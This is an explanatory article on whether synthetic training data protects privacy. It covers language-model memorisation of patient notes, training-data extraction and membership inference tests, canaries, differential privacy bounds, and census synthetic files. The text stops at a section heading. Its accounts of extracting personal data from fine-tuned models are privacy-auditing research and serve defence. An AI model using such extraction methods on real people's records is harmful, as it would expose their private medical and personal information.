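# Can synthetic training data keep models from leaking sensitive records?

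## What synthetic data is and how records leak from models

Synthetic data are artificial records that a model or procedure produces to stand in for real ones. Organisations use them when real records are scarce, expensive to collect or too private to share. Government bodies in the United States, Britain and Israel have begun to release synthetic census data, according to Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, and commercial suppliers offer similar services to insurers, banks and hospitals. Developers of language models also use synthetic data, hoping that a model trained on invented patient notes or bank messages will learn the general patterns of the real ones but nothing about the people in them.

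Whether that works depends on how the synthetic records were made and on who can examine what. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private "common and dangerous" in their survey, *How to DP-fy Your Data*. A model that generates synthetic records can memorise real ones and reproduce them almost unchanged.

### From patient notes to a working model

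Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters. A general-purpose model writes fluent prose but has not been trained on the hospital's abbreviations or referral habits. The hospital therefore plans to fine-tune one, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The hospital's most useful dataset for this is its archive of patient notes.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, measured what can happen when a developer trains on such notes directly. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices, with names left in. They then gave the model roughly what an appointment reminder contains (a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location) and had it write a note. In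 95.9% of cases, the note included a passage of at least 30 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) copied exactly from that patient's own file. When a generated note disclosed an abortion, bipolar disorder or HIV, the patient had the condition at least 98% of the time, in a test group where about half did. These figures describe a bad case, because the team trained only on patients with a sensitive diagnosis and tested the raw model before the further training that turns such a model into a chat assistant. That further training might suppress some of the copying.

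Synthetic data adds steps between the hospital's private notes and the outside world. The notes go into a generator, the statistical or language model that produces the synthetic records. The hospital then fine-tunes a target model on those records and deploys it. An outside user, perhaps at a smaller clinic that licenses the system, types a request and reads the reply. A fact about a patient reaches this user only if it passes through every earlier step.

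Outsiders may also get a look in elsewhere along the chain, and their powers differ from place to place:

- If the hospital publishes the synthetic notes, anyone can read them, compare them with what they know about a patient, and train models of their own on them.
- If the hospital lets people query the target model through a chat window or a programming interface, they see its answers and, on some systems, the probability of each word.
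- If someone holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they can compute the probability of any sentence they like, as often as they like, where the hospital cannot watch.

Researchers call query access "black-box" and possession of the weights "white-box", and the generator can be exposed in both ways too. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, suppliers between 2018 and 2022 mostly used a generator to make one dataset and then discarded it, whereas current products let customers query the generator, adapt it and draw unlimited data from it. A hospital that publishes only the synthetic notes can delete the generator or lock it away, which leaves an attacker with less to work with. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on a model they had fine-tuned on emails from the energy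 company Enron. Detecting whether a planted email had been in the training data was much harder for an attacker with 100,000 synthetic emails than for one with the model, though still possible.

### What can leak about one patient

Ines Varga is an invented patient. She is 58, pilots a harbour ferry and has hairy cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer. Her notes also mention an antidepressant that she has not told her employer about.

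Identity disclosure happens when someone links a released record to a named person. The synthetic notes might give Varga a new name and address but still describe a 58-year-old ferry pilot with hairy cell leukaemia, and any colleague who reads them will recognise Varga. Removing names does little to prevent this, because occupation, place and family history can be enough to identify someone.

Attribute disclosure happens when someone learns a sensitive fact about a person from the release. Varga's employer knows her date of birth and the day of her last appointment. If he asks the target model to write up that visit and the text mentions an antidepressant, he has learned something, even if the model copied no sentence from her file. Such a leak is hard to tell from a good guess, since a model could suggest depression from a patient's age and sex alone. To separate the two, Ronaghi and colleagues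 compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. They scored the model by AUROC, the probability that a patient with a diagnosis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. With public facts such as age and occupation, the average AUROC was 0.528, and being in the training data made no difference. With the appointment details, the AUROC was 0.223 higher for patients in the training data than for the comparison group, and this difference measures the leak.

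Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, explains that this can reveal a diagnosis: if a developer trains a model only on people with one disease, showing that a person's record was in the training data shows that the person has the disease. An insurer with a copy of Varga's referral letter could test it against a model built from the leukaemia clinic's notes. The same test on a model built from the whole hospital's records would reveal less, since half the town may have been a patient there. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, 2025), an early-stage study of models fine-tuned on health records, found limited but measurable leakage of this kind.

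Extraction means getting a model to output, or assign high probability to, text from its training data. For example, someone types the opening lines of Varga's note and the model continues with her telephone number. Maricato tested this on Pythia-6.9B, a research model whose training text is public. He took 500 training documents that contained an email address or telephone number, gave the model the words just before it, and drew 32 continuations for each document. For 83 documents, or 16.6%, the model produced the exact address or number, and did not produce it when given words from an unrelated document instead. This control is important because people can coax a language model into writing almost any string, so producing a string does not prove that the model stored it, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?*

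European data protection law treats data as anonymous only if the risks of singling a person out, linking records about them and inferring facts about them are low enough. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that a successful attack is evidence that a release fails that standard, and that the test should cover the generator as well as the published dataset.

### Why models memorise, and how a canary measures it

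Training adjusts a model's weights so that the training text becomes more probable. For most of a hospital's notes, a general rule is enough, because thousands of patients take blood pressure tablets and their notes look alike. No other note helps to predict Varga's, so the model can make hers more probable only by storing something specific to it.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) turns this observation into a theory. Real datasets have a long tail of rare and atypical cases, with too few examples of each for a model to learn a general rule. A model that memorises those cases can come closer to the best achievable accuracy than one that does not. If the hospital's model performs well on rare diseases, that may be partly because it has memorised information about the few people who have them.

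Repetition has a similar effect, because every further copy pushes the weights in the same direction. Doctors often copy the history from the last visit into today's note. In the family-practice data, 37.5% of the memorised passages that were both medically revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Templates, which repeat across patients, accounted for 36% of memorised tokens, including stock phrases such as "negative for chest pain". A model that recites these phrases doesn't expose any patient, so a raw count of copied words overstates the harm.

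The amount of training data also matters. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. In their experiments, models memorised individual texts until that capacity was full, then began to replace specifics with general patterns. They conclude that most modern models have seen too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average text was in the training set. A hospital's fine-tuning run has far less data per parameter. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or close to 1,900 tokens per parameter. The family-practice notes came to about one billion tokens for nine billion parameters, or one token for every nine parameters. The comparison is rough, because earlier training has already used much of the model's capacity, but it suggests that the conclusion about very large training sets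 does not apply to small private ones.

To measure memorisation without endangering anybody, researchers plant canaries. A canary is a made-up record that goes into the training data so that its leakage can be traced. Nobody is harmed if it comes out, and a model that has it must have got it from the planted copy. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) set out the method, with a test on Smart Compose, a Google system trained on billions of sequences. The tester picks a fixed format with a random part, say "the patient's locker code is" followed by four digits, inserts it and trains the model. Then the tester ranks every possible code by how probable the model makes it. If Y is the set of possible codes and the true one comes out at rank r, then

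exposure = log₂|Y| − log₂ r

There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. A true code at the top of the list has an exposure of 13.3 bits, one at rank 100 has 6.6 bits, and one in the middle, where chance would put it on average, has about 1 bit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to fine-tuned models and favors ranking over simply checking the model's output because ranking detects a slight rise in probability even when the model never writes the code. Since the maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, values from tests with different candidate sets are not directly comparable.

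Canaries can also be artificial patient records. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) used simulation software to produce 5,000 such records and mixed in 100 canaries, each with an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib". They tested recall by giving the model a patient's record up to the point where the drug name should follow, and separately by asking it which drug the patient took. They needed the second test because a model may fail to recite a record and still answer questions about it. The team planted some canaries once and others up to 64 times, and after ordinary fine-tuning the leakage generally grew with the number of copies.

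Every such test needs a baseline, since a model may rate a canary as fairly probable just because it is ordinary English. Mitchell and colleagues made 6,000 canaries by one process, planted 3,000 in the training data and held back the rest. The difference between the two groups measures the effect of training.

### Four ways to make synthetic text

The hospital can leave its notes out and work from public knowledge. It can ask an ordinary language model for a discharge letter about an elderly man with heart failure, then repeat the request with thousands of variations. It could also use simulators or paid writers. Because this text is produced without Varga's notes, it cannot leak them. But Ponomareva and colleagues observe that it can be very hard to match the properties of real data this way, or even to check how close the match is, because the check requires the real data.

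Rewriting keeps much closer to the source. A language model paraphrases each private note, so every real note has one artificial counterpart. The protection depends heavily on the instruction. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an instruction to paraphrase the record and preserve every medical fact left the patient's name, address and made-up drug in place. They then tried privacy-aware rewriting, which adds an instruction to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones. The patient got a new name, birthday and town, and the made-up drug became imatinib, a real cancer medicine, while the common diagnoses and drugs stayed the same. In the rewritten notes, Varga might become a bus driver with a more common illness, which would hide her but also remove what the notes had to teach about hairy cell leukaemia. The method does not guarantee that the rewriting model will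 spot every telling detail.

A third method is to fine-tune a generator on the notes and sample new ones from it. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the Enron emails, gave it the same short request 100,000 times and kept the replies. With this method, no synthetic note is a version of a particular real one, and the hospital can produce as many as it wants. But the generator has trained on the private notes and may have memorised parts of them, so a sampled note may contain pieces of Varga's.

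The fourth option is to add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output. The hospital can apply it while fine-tuning the generator, or while using the private notes to choose among texts that a public model has proposed. Both methods add random noise wherever the private notes influence the result. Text made only from public knowledge doesn't need this limit, as long as nobody uses the notes to select or correct it.

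### What differential privacy guarantees

Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as the whole process that turns notes into synthetic notes. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes Varga's data and the other does not. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

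Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality means that Varga's presence in the data can make any result an attacker hopes to see more likely by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, her data make no difference. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is 2,981. Practitioners usually set δ below one divided by the number of people in the data. Ponomareva and colleagues describe values of ε under one as strong protection and values under ten as a reasonable choice. The inequality holds even if the attacker already has everyone else's records.

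A buyer should check what unit the guarantee protects. If the hospital applies it to single notes, it protects each note but not the patient as a whole. The guarantee weakens as a patient's notes add up, so ε = 1 per note can mean ε = 14 for a patient with 14 notes, the average in the family practices, which formally guarantees almost nothing. Ponomareva and colleagues advise setting the limit per person or larger group wherever possible.

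Differential privacy is especially attractive for synthetic data because further processing of a private output does not weaken the guarantee. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves a general form of this rule. The inequality covers every set of outputs, so it covers every test that anyone could run on them, including training a target model on the synthetic notes and then questioning it. The hospital can therefore edit the notes, train ten models on them and give the weights away without changing ε.

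The rule stops applying once someone uses the real notes again. If the hospital finishes by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred genuine letters to improve its style, the earlier guarantee does not cover those letters. If a second release has its own guarantee, the privacy losses add up, so two releases at ε = 1 give at most ε = 2 in total. Quality checks can also weaken privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro criticise suppliers who give customers exact scores for how close each synthetic dataset is to the real records, because every score is a new calculation on the private data.

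### What ε means for an attacker

A membership inference attack can miss people who were in the data or flag people who were not. The true positive rate is the share of people in the data whom the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people outside the data whom it flags.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attack should be judged by its true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, 0.1% or less, because overall accuracy can hide a serious leak. The paper compares an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses blindly about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anyone, and its AUROC would still be only about 0.51. The paper also reports the reverse case, a simple attack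 on an image classifier that was right 60% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training images.

Population size is another reason to focus on low false positive rates. If the training data includes 1,000 patients of the leukaemia clinic, in a city of one million, an attack with a false positive rate of 10% wrongly flags 99,900 residents, so being flagged means very little. At 0.1% it wrongly flags 999, and only around that rate can a flag begin to count as evidence that a particular resident is in the training data.

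Differential privacy sets a ceiling on what any attack can achieve. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Taking S to be all the outputs that lead the attacker to answer "she was in the data", the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Taking S to be the outputs that lead to the answer "she was not", and rearranging, gives

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

Kairouz and colleagues show that limits of this form, applied to every pair of datasets and every test, are equivalent to the definition itself. The attacker has to respect both, so the lower one counts. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and ε = 1, the first formula gives 2.718 × 0.001, or about 0.27%. At ε = 8 it gives 2,981 × 0.001, which is almost 3 and rules out nothing, since no rate can exceed 1. The second formula then takes over with 1 − 0.000335 × 0.999, or about 99.97%. Leaving out δ, which is too small to matter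 here, the ceilings are:

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

In the imagined city, if ε = 1, the best possible attack that wrongly flags 999 non-patients would on average correctly flag fewer than three of the clinic's 1,000 patients. If ε = 8, the formula no longer rules out an attack that flags nearly all 1,000 patients along with the same number of non-patients, in which case about half the people flagged would be patients.

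That is a limit on the worst case, and actual procedures can do much better than a single value of ε implies. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined a model trained with DP-SGD, the standard method, which clips each example's influence on the model and adds noise. Based on the model's ε and δ alone, an attack with a false positive rate of 10% might have caught up to 99.95% of the members. An exact analysis of the same training run lowered that limit to 61%. Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to replace ε and δ with the parameter of a related definition, Gaussian differential privacy. That parameter reproduced the exact limits almost without error for large image classifiers and for the system that protects the US census.

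## The case that invented records protect people

The oldest argument for synthetic data is that an intruder cannot trace a record to a person who does not exist. It dates from 1993, thirteen years before Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy, and agencies still use it. In 2023 the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics asked contractors for a synthetic version of its survey of new US doctorates. It expected the original data to stay anonymous because "synthetic records do not correspond with real ones". *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (Hu and Bowen, 2023) quotes this line to explain the method's appeal.

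The statisticians who built the agencies' synthetic files make a more cautious case. They accept that the files still reveal some information about real people, but argue that an agency can measure how much before publishing and keep the amount small.

### Rubin's and Little's proposals

Agencies have traditionally altered survey records before publishing them, by capping the highest incomes, swapping values between people or adding random noise. Reiter's *Synthetic Data*, a review of synthetic data's first thirty years, explains that agencies usually alter records only lightly so that the data stay useful. Outsiders now have far more data and computing power to link the altered records to other files, and heavier alteration would spoil the data for research.

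In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that agencies publish simulated data instead of real records. Most people thought no agency would ever do it. Rubin's idea came from his work on unanswered survey questions. A statistician can fill in a missing answer by fitting a model to the answers people did give and drawing a plausible value from it. The statistician repeats the draw several times because a single guess would look more certain than it is. Rubin treated everyone the survey had not reached as a respondent who had left every question blank. The agency could fill in those blanks for the whole population, draw a fresh sample from the result and publish that sample in several versions. Since a national survey reaches only a small share of the population, the fresh sample can leave out the real respondents.

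In the same journal issue, Roderick Little made a milder suggestion. The agency would keep the real respondents and replace only some of their values, either the sensitive answers or the details that could identify someone. It could also limit the replacement to the people most at risk. In its Survey of Consumer Finances, the Federal Reserve Board replaces only the money amounts that carry a high disclosure risk. The US Census Bureau does something similar in its American Community Survey for people in prisons, shelters and other group quarters.

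The argument that synthetic records describe people who do not exist fits Rubin's version much better than Little's. In *Bayesian Estimation of Attribute and Identification Disclosure Risks in Synthetic Data*, Hu (2018) imagines a file of 1,000 people in which the agency has replaced age, date of birth and income but kept the real gender, marital status and county. An intruder who knows that someone took part, and knows that person's gender and county, has a reasonable chance of picking out the right record. If the agency replaces all six variables, no record belongs to that person, and several authors have concluded that identity disclosure no longer applies. Hu generally agrees but notes that attribute disclosure remains possible.

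The term "fully synthetic" has also broadened since 1993. Hu and Bowen point out that people now use it for any file in which the agency replaced every variable, even if the agency started from the real respondents and never built a synthetic population. The records in such a file may still resemble particular respondents, depending on how the agency drew the values.

### Drawing an invented person

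Suppose an agency has surveyed 1,000 adults, including Ines Varga, the ferry pilot. It has recorded three things about each of them: age, whether they have a job, and yearly earnings. A model of all three together can be hard to write down, so the agency splits it into a chain of simpler models:

f(age, job, earnings) = f(age) × f(job | age) × f(earnings | age, job)

The vertical bar means "given". The agency fits each model to the real answers, then builds an invented person from left to right.

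1. It estimates how ages are spread across the survey and draws one, say 47.
2. It fits a logistic regression, which turns age into a probability of having a job. For a 47-year-old the model gives 80%. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.35, which is below 0.8, so the invented person has a job.
3. It fits a linear regression of the logarithm of earnings on age, using the people who have jobs. For a 47-year-old the prediction is 10.6, or about $40,000, and real people scatter around it. The computer draws a random deviation of 0.3, which brings the figure to 10.9, or about $54,000.

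Without the random deviation, every employed 47-year-old in the file would earn exactly $40,000. The agency repeats the steps 1,000 times. Varga's answers affect the result only through the fitted models, which also use the answers of 999 other people.

Statisticians call this approach sequential regression, and survey researchers first used it to fill in missing answers. The method needs many refinements to work on real files. In *Final Report to the Social Security Administration*, Abowd, Stinson and Benedetto (2006) arranged more than 600 variables in a tree with nine levels so that, for example, nobody could have a second marriage without a first. They fitted separate models for separate groups of people and used a statistical criterion to choose the predictors.

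The researchers made two choices that weaken the idea that the records describe nobody. First, they predicted each of a respondent's values from that person's other values, so someone with an unusual life tends to get an unusual synthetic record. Second, for some variables they used the Bayesian bootstrap, which groups similar people and fills in a person's value by copying it from a randomly chosen member of their group, sometimes several variables at a time. A synthetic record can therefore contain real values from someone else's record.

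### Several copies and how to combine them

A survey of 1,000 people gives only an estimate of how earnings depend on age, and synthetic data from one set of fitted models would hide that uncertainty. The agency therefore makes several synthetic copies, varying the models slightly each time within the range the real data support. If 75% of a sample answers yes to a question, one copy might use 73% and the next 76%. Hu and Bowen list three, five, ten and twenty as common numbers of copies.

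A researcher runs the same analysis on every copy and averages the answers. The margin of error takes more work. Let m be the number of copies, v̄ the average of the squared standard errors that the researcher gets within each copy, and b the variance of the estimates from one copy to the next. For partially synthetic data, the total variance is

T = v̄ + b/m

and for Rubin's fully synthetic samples it is

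T = (1 + 1/m) × b − v̄

Suppose five copies give average earnings of 39, 40, 41, 42 and 43 thousand dollars, each with a standard error of one thousand. The combined estimate is 41 thousand, v̄ is 1 and b is 2.5. The first formula gives a T of 1.5 and a standard error of about $1,220. The second gives a T of 2 and a standard error of about $1,410. A researcher who used only one copy would have reported a standard error of $1,000, which is too small.

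The second formula subtracts v̄ because each of Rubin's copies is a fresh sample of invented people. The differences between copies therefore include sampling error from the simulation, which the subtraction removes. With few copies the result can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Abowd and colleagues ran into this with a related formula that also allows for missing answers, and they advised users to leave out the subtracted term when it happens. Hu and Bowen add that a file in which the agency replaced every value for the real respondents needs the first formula, even though people call it fully synthetic.

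Some statisticians want to release fewer synthetic copies of a dataset. Raab, Nowok and Dibben, who were preparing synthetic extracts from long-running British studies, derived simpler variance estimates for large files in which every value is synthetic, in *Practical data synthesis for large samples* (2014). With these estimates, an agency need not vary the models from copy to copy. Fewer copies are also safer because an intruder can combine information across them, as the National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) explains.

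### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

The best-documented product of this work is the SIPP Synthetic Beta. SIPP is the Survey of Income and Program Participation, in which the Census Bureau asks American households about income, work and benefits. Around 2000, a committee from the Census Bureau, the Social Security Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and the Congressional Budget Office wanted to link the survey to tax and benefit records so outside researchers could study retirement and disability.

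The survey records were already public, without names. Anyone could have matched them to the new file and learned the respondents' lifetime earnings. The committee concluded that it could safely add very few survey variables to the tax records, so it let the Census Bureau try synthetic data.

The Bureau had made the first preliminary version by 2003. Version 4.0, which Abowd and colleagues delivered in 2006, covered about 261,000 people and came in 16 copies. The team kept the real gender, marital status and type of Social Security benefit and replaced everything else. Filling the gaps in the real data took about two months on two 64-processor computers, and producing the synthetic copies took another three weeks.

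The team allowed a synthetic birth date to differ from the real one by at most a year, and a synthetic monthly benefit by at most $50. These limits kept the file accurate, but someone who found a respondent's record would have learned that person's benefit almost exactly. Protection for those two variables therefore depended almost entirely on nobody being able to find the record.

Later versions covered more people and kept fewer real values. Version 6.0, from 2015, had 783,781 people and kept real values only for gender and the link between spouses. The Bureau still described the file as partially synthetic in *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta* (2013). It described version 7.0, released in December 2018, as fully synthetic in *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta v7.0*. Even the pattern of missing answers is synthetic in that version, and there are four copies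 of the file instead of 16. Researchers apply for access, and the Bureau urges them to have their results checked against the confidential data before publishing. *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned* compares results from the file with results from those data.

### How the Bureau tested the file

Before each release, the Bureau tried to break its own protection. It assumed an intruder would use the public survey records, which describe the same respondents, to try to match synthetic records to the respondents they came from. To name a respondent, the intruder would then need a second link, to a list with names and addresses.

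In the 2006 tests, Abowd and colleagues gave themselves advantages that no outsider would have. They matched records against the Bureau's confidential file, used the correct answers to tune the matching, and divided the data so that the right record was always among the candidates.

Their first method compares two records variable by variable and adds up points. If true pairs agree on a variable with probability m and false pairs with probability u, agreement adds ln(m/u) points. True pairs agreed on Hispanic origin 89% of the time and false pairs 82%, so agreement was worth only 0.08 points. Agreement on a marker for people with more than three marriages was worth 5.3. The method never linked more than 1.2% of records correctly in any slice of the file, and it made about a hundred false links for every true one.

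The second method measures the distance between records across 163 variables and picks the closest. The strongest distance measure used information that an intruder could not have about the errors in the synthetic values. It found the right record for 1.09% of people overall and 2.91% in the worst group. With the measure that the team thought an intruder was most likely to use, the rate in the worst group was 2.2%.

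Benedetto and Stinson (2015), in *Disclosure Review Board Memo*, repeated the distance test on version 6.0 and got much lower rates.

| | Version 4.0 (2006) | Version 6.0 (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 261,000 | 783,781 |
| Real values left in | Gender, marital status, type of benefit | Gender, link between spouses |
| Correct links, strongest distance measure | 1.09% overall, 2.91% in the worst group | About 0.1% of single people, 0.3% of couples |
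| Correct links by blind guessing | About 0.01% | About 0.01% |

The last row, for a file with no connection to the respondents, follows from the size of the slices, which held about 10,000 records each. The 2006 file was about a hundred times more revealing than that, and the 2015 file ten to thirty times, so the synthetic records did carry information about real respondents. An intruder who accepted the closest match in the 2006 file would still have been wrong about 99 times in 100, and more often in practice, because an outsider would have had to search far more than 10,000 records at a time.

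The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which has to approve such files, applied two standards. The share of correct links should not be "excessively large", and an intruder's claimed links should be correct no more than about half the time. Both versions passed easily. In 2006 the right record was about as likely to be the second or third closest as the closest, so an intruder who had found the right person would have had little reason to believe it. The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page calls the probability of linking a version 7.0 record to an actual person "negligible".

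The 2006 tests used only one of the 16 copies, and Abowd and colleagues acknowledged that they still had to examine the release of all 16. For the next version, the Bureau assumed that an intruder could match up and average all the copies. This made the intruder's matching less accurate, probably because averaging brought the wrong candidates closer along with the right one. The Bureau also considered an intruder who knew a person's complete earnings history and could use one simple distance measure to find the right record 4% to 8% of the time. The Bureau judged even this acceptable because the intruder would still be wrong more than nine times in ten.

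All these rates measure identity disclosure, not how well somebody could guess a respondent's earnings from the file without finding that person's record. They are also averages over large groups, which can hide a serious risk for a few people with unusual lives. Having had four marriages counted for far more in the matching than Hispanic origin, which suggests that the risk was uneven.

### Synthetic business records

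The Census Bureau had even less choice with business data. Its Longitudinal Business Database lists the payroll and number of employees of every US business establishment with paid staff, for every year since 1975. The figures come from tax files, and the law protects even the fact that an establishment filed a return.

Reiter, who co-wrote the 2011 paper that introduced the synthetic version, explains why the older methods failed. Capping the largest values would have left most of the exact figures in place. The Census Bureau would have had to swap so many values that relationships between variables disappeared. Random noise would have had to be enormous, because a few establishments are far larger than the rest of their industry. The Bureau and the tax authority were willing to release a public version only if it was synthetic, so the Bureau built one with a chain of models like the three-variable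 example, fitted separately for each industry, and put it on its website.

The disclosure tests were much less thorough than those for the SIPP file. The Bureau checked whether large synthetic employment figures came too close to the real ones in particular years. It also checked when the establishments given each synthetic start year had really opened. If every establishment with a synthetic start year of 1987 had opened in 1987, the synthetic value would have revealed the real one, so the Bureau wanted the real years to be well spread. Reiter notes that these checks examined one variable at a time, assumed an attacker with no outside knowledge and produced no numerical measure of risk. There is therefore no match rate to compare with the SIPP figures. The assumption about outside knowledge matters a good deal here, since a competitor or supplier may know roughly how many people a factory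 employs.

Germany's Institute for Employment Research has made synthetic versions of the IAB Establishment Panel, its survey of employers. Reiter also lists synthetic data projects at the statistical offices of Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom.

### What the model carries over

Critics object that invented records still depend on real people, because the agency fitted the generator to real people's answers. Reiter, an advocate of the method, gives the example of a file with four yes-or-no variables, where only one person in the real data answered no to all four. The agency draws synthetic records with the same frequencies as the real ones. A combination of answers that nobody gave can then never come up, so if "no" to all four appears in the synthetic file, an attacker knows that someone in the real data gave those answers. With 1,000 real people and 1,000 synthetic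 records, the chance that this combination appears at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

A model can also predict some people too well. If Varga is the only ferry pilot in the survey and the model sets a separate earnings level for each occupation, it can learn the level for ferry pilots only from her pay. The invented pilots in every copy will then earn roughly what she earns, and a colleague who knows that she took part can average their earnings and come close to hers.

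Hu describes an intruder who already has the real records of 999 out of 1,000 people and tries to reconstruct the last one from the synthetic file. Differential privacy protects against this intruder, but a synthetic file without it may not. The National Academies also conclude that fully synthetic data can leak, especially if the generator follows the original data too closely.

The defenders agree with most of this but answer that every useful release has the same problem. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), most of them at the Census Bureau, note in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that US statistical agencies have accepted since 1978 that any release from confidential data carries some risk. They add that a file that gave accurate answers to every possible question would, mathematically, let anyone reconstruct the confidential data, so an agency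 has to give up some accuracy to protect anybody. On this view, the agency should weigh the size of the risk against the benefit to the public. Two of the authors, Abowd and Reiter, helped build the synthetic files, although the group recommends the way of measuring risk that underlies differential privacy.

An agency can reduce the risk by making its model less faithful to the real data. In Reiter's example, it could give all 16 combinations a small probability, so that a synthetic record with four no's would no longer prove anything. Abowd and colleagues did this for the survey weights in the SIPP file, which show how many Americans each respondent stands for. The weights depended on which of 55,552 possible combinations of characteristics a person had. Before drawing synthetic weights, the team added the same small amount to every combination, chosen to give enough protection.

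Hu, Savitsky and Williams (2021), in *Risk-Efficient Bayesian Data Synthesis for Privacy Protection*, apply the same idea person by person. They worked with 6,208 households from the US Consumer Expenditure Surveys and replaced only family income, which ranged from a loss of about $7,000 to about $1.8 million. Their intruder knows a household's real income and the gender, age group and education of the person who answered for it. The intruder looks at the synthetic records that share those three characteristics and picks at random among the ones with an income close to the real one. The risk for the household is

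risk = (matching records with an income that is not close ÷ all matching records) × T

where T is 1 if the household's own synthetic income is close to the real one, and 0 if it is not. Suppose ten records match and only two, including the household's own, have a close income. The risk is then 8/10, or 0.8. If seven of the ten are close, it falls to 0.3, because the household has company. If its own synthetic income has moved far away, the risk is zero, since the intruder will pick somebody else.

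The agency calculates this risk for every household in the real data, then refits the model and gives the riskiest households less influence on it. This lowered the risk overall but raised it for some moderate-risk households, because riskier households near them in the data had shifted away and left them isolated. Hu and colleagues call this effect "whack-a-mole" and reduced it by calculating the risks for pairs of households, which also made the synthetic incomes more accurate. They also found that many high-risk households had incomes far below the top, so the survey's usual practice of capping the largest values doesn't protect them.

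The result still depends on what the agency assumes about the intruder, including the radius within which an income counts as close. A smaller radius leaves fewer neighbours for a household to hide among, but also makes the household's own synthetic income less likely to fall inside. Hu and colleagues concede that an agency may be unable to verify such assumptions, and note that differential privacy does not need them. Reiter finds no agreed standard for testing synthetic data before release, and calls the checks that agencies do run "ad hoc".

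## The case that only a mathematical guarantee protects people

When the Census Bureau tested the SIPP file, it assumed particular intruders and methods of matching records. Another school holds that no set of such tests can show that a release is safe. This view began among computer scientists, and many of the Bureau's own statisticians now share it. Publishing enough accurate statistics about a group of people in effect publishes their records. A failed attack shows only that one attacker, using one method and one set of outside data, did not succeed. Protection therefore has to hold against every attacker, including future ones, and only a mathematical limit such as differential privacy can guarantee that. The Bureau accepted this argument and rebuilt the 2020 census's privacy protections around differential privacy.

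### From statistics back to records

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved the first step of this argument. They considered a database with one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people, such as whether they take an antidepressant. The curator won't reveal any single answer but will count the yeses in any group a user names, adding an error of up to E to each count. An attacker asks about every possible group, then searches for a list of n answers that agrees with all the replies to within E.

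If the attacker's list gives a count within E of the curator's reply for every group of people, the list must be nearly right. Among the people it wrongly marks "yes", the true count of "yes" answers is zero, and the list's count is the size of the group. Both counts lie within E of the curator's reply, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2E people "no", so it is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 1,000 people and replies that are off by at most 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right.

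Nobody could carry out this attack, because 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, far too many to ask about. Dinur and Nissim's second result gives a more practical attack. If the errors are well below the square root of n, where n is the number of people in the database, the number of random groups the attacker must ask about grows only slightly faster than n, and a computer can find the list quickly. To prevent this, the curator of a database of a million people must either let the errors approach a thousand or answer far fewer questions.

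The 2010 US census produced about 150 billion statistics from about 1.5 billion individual answers, or about a hundred per answer, although many were zeros in empty tables (Abowd and Hawes, 2023, *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*). In small places, reconstructing a person's record from these tables is quick. One table for a census block in Yankton, South Dakota, shows a single resident, who is White. A second shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Combining the three tables gives his full record, which none of them contains alone.

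### Why a passed test is weak evidence

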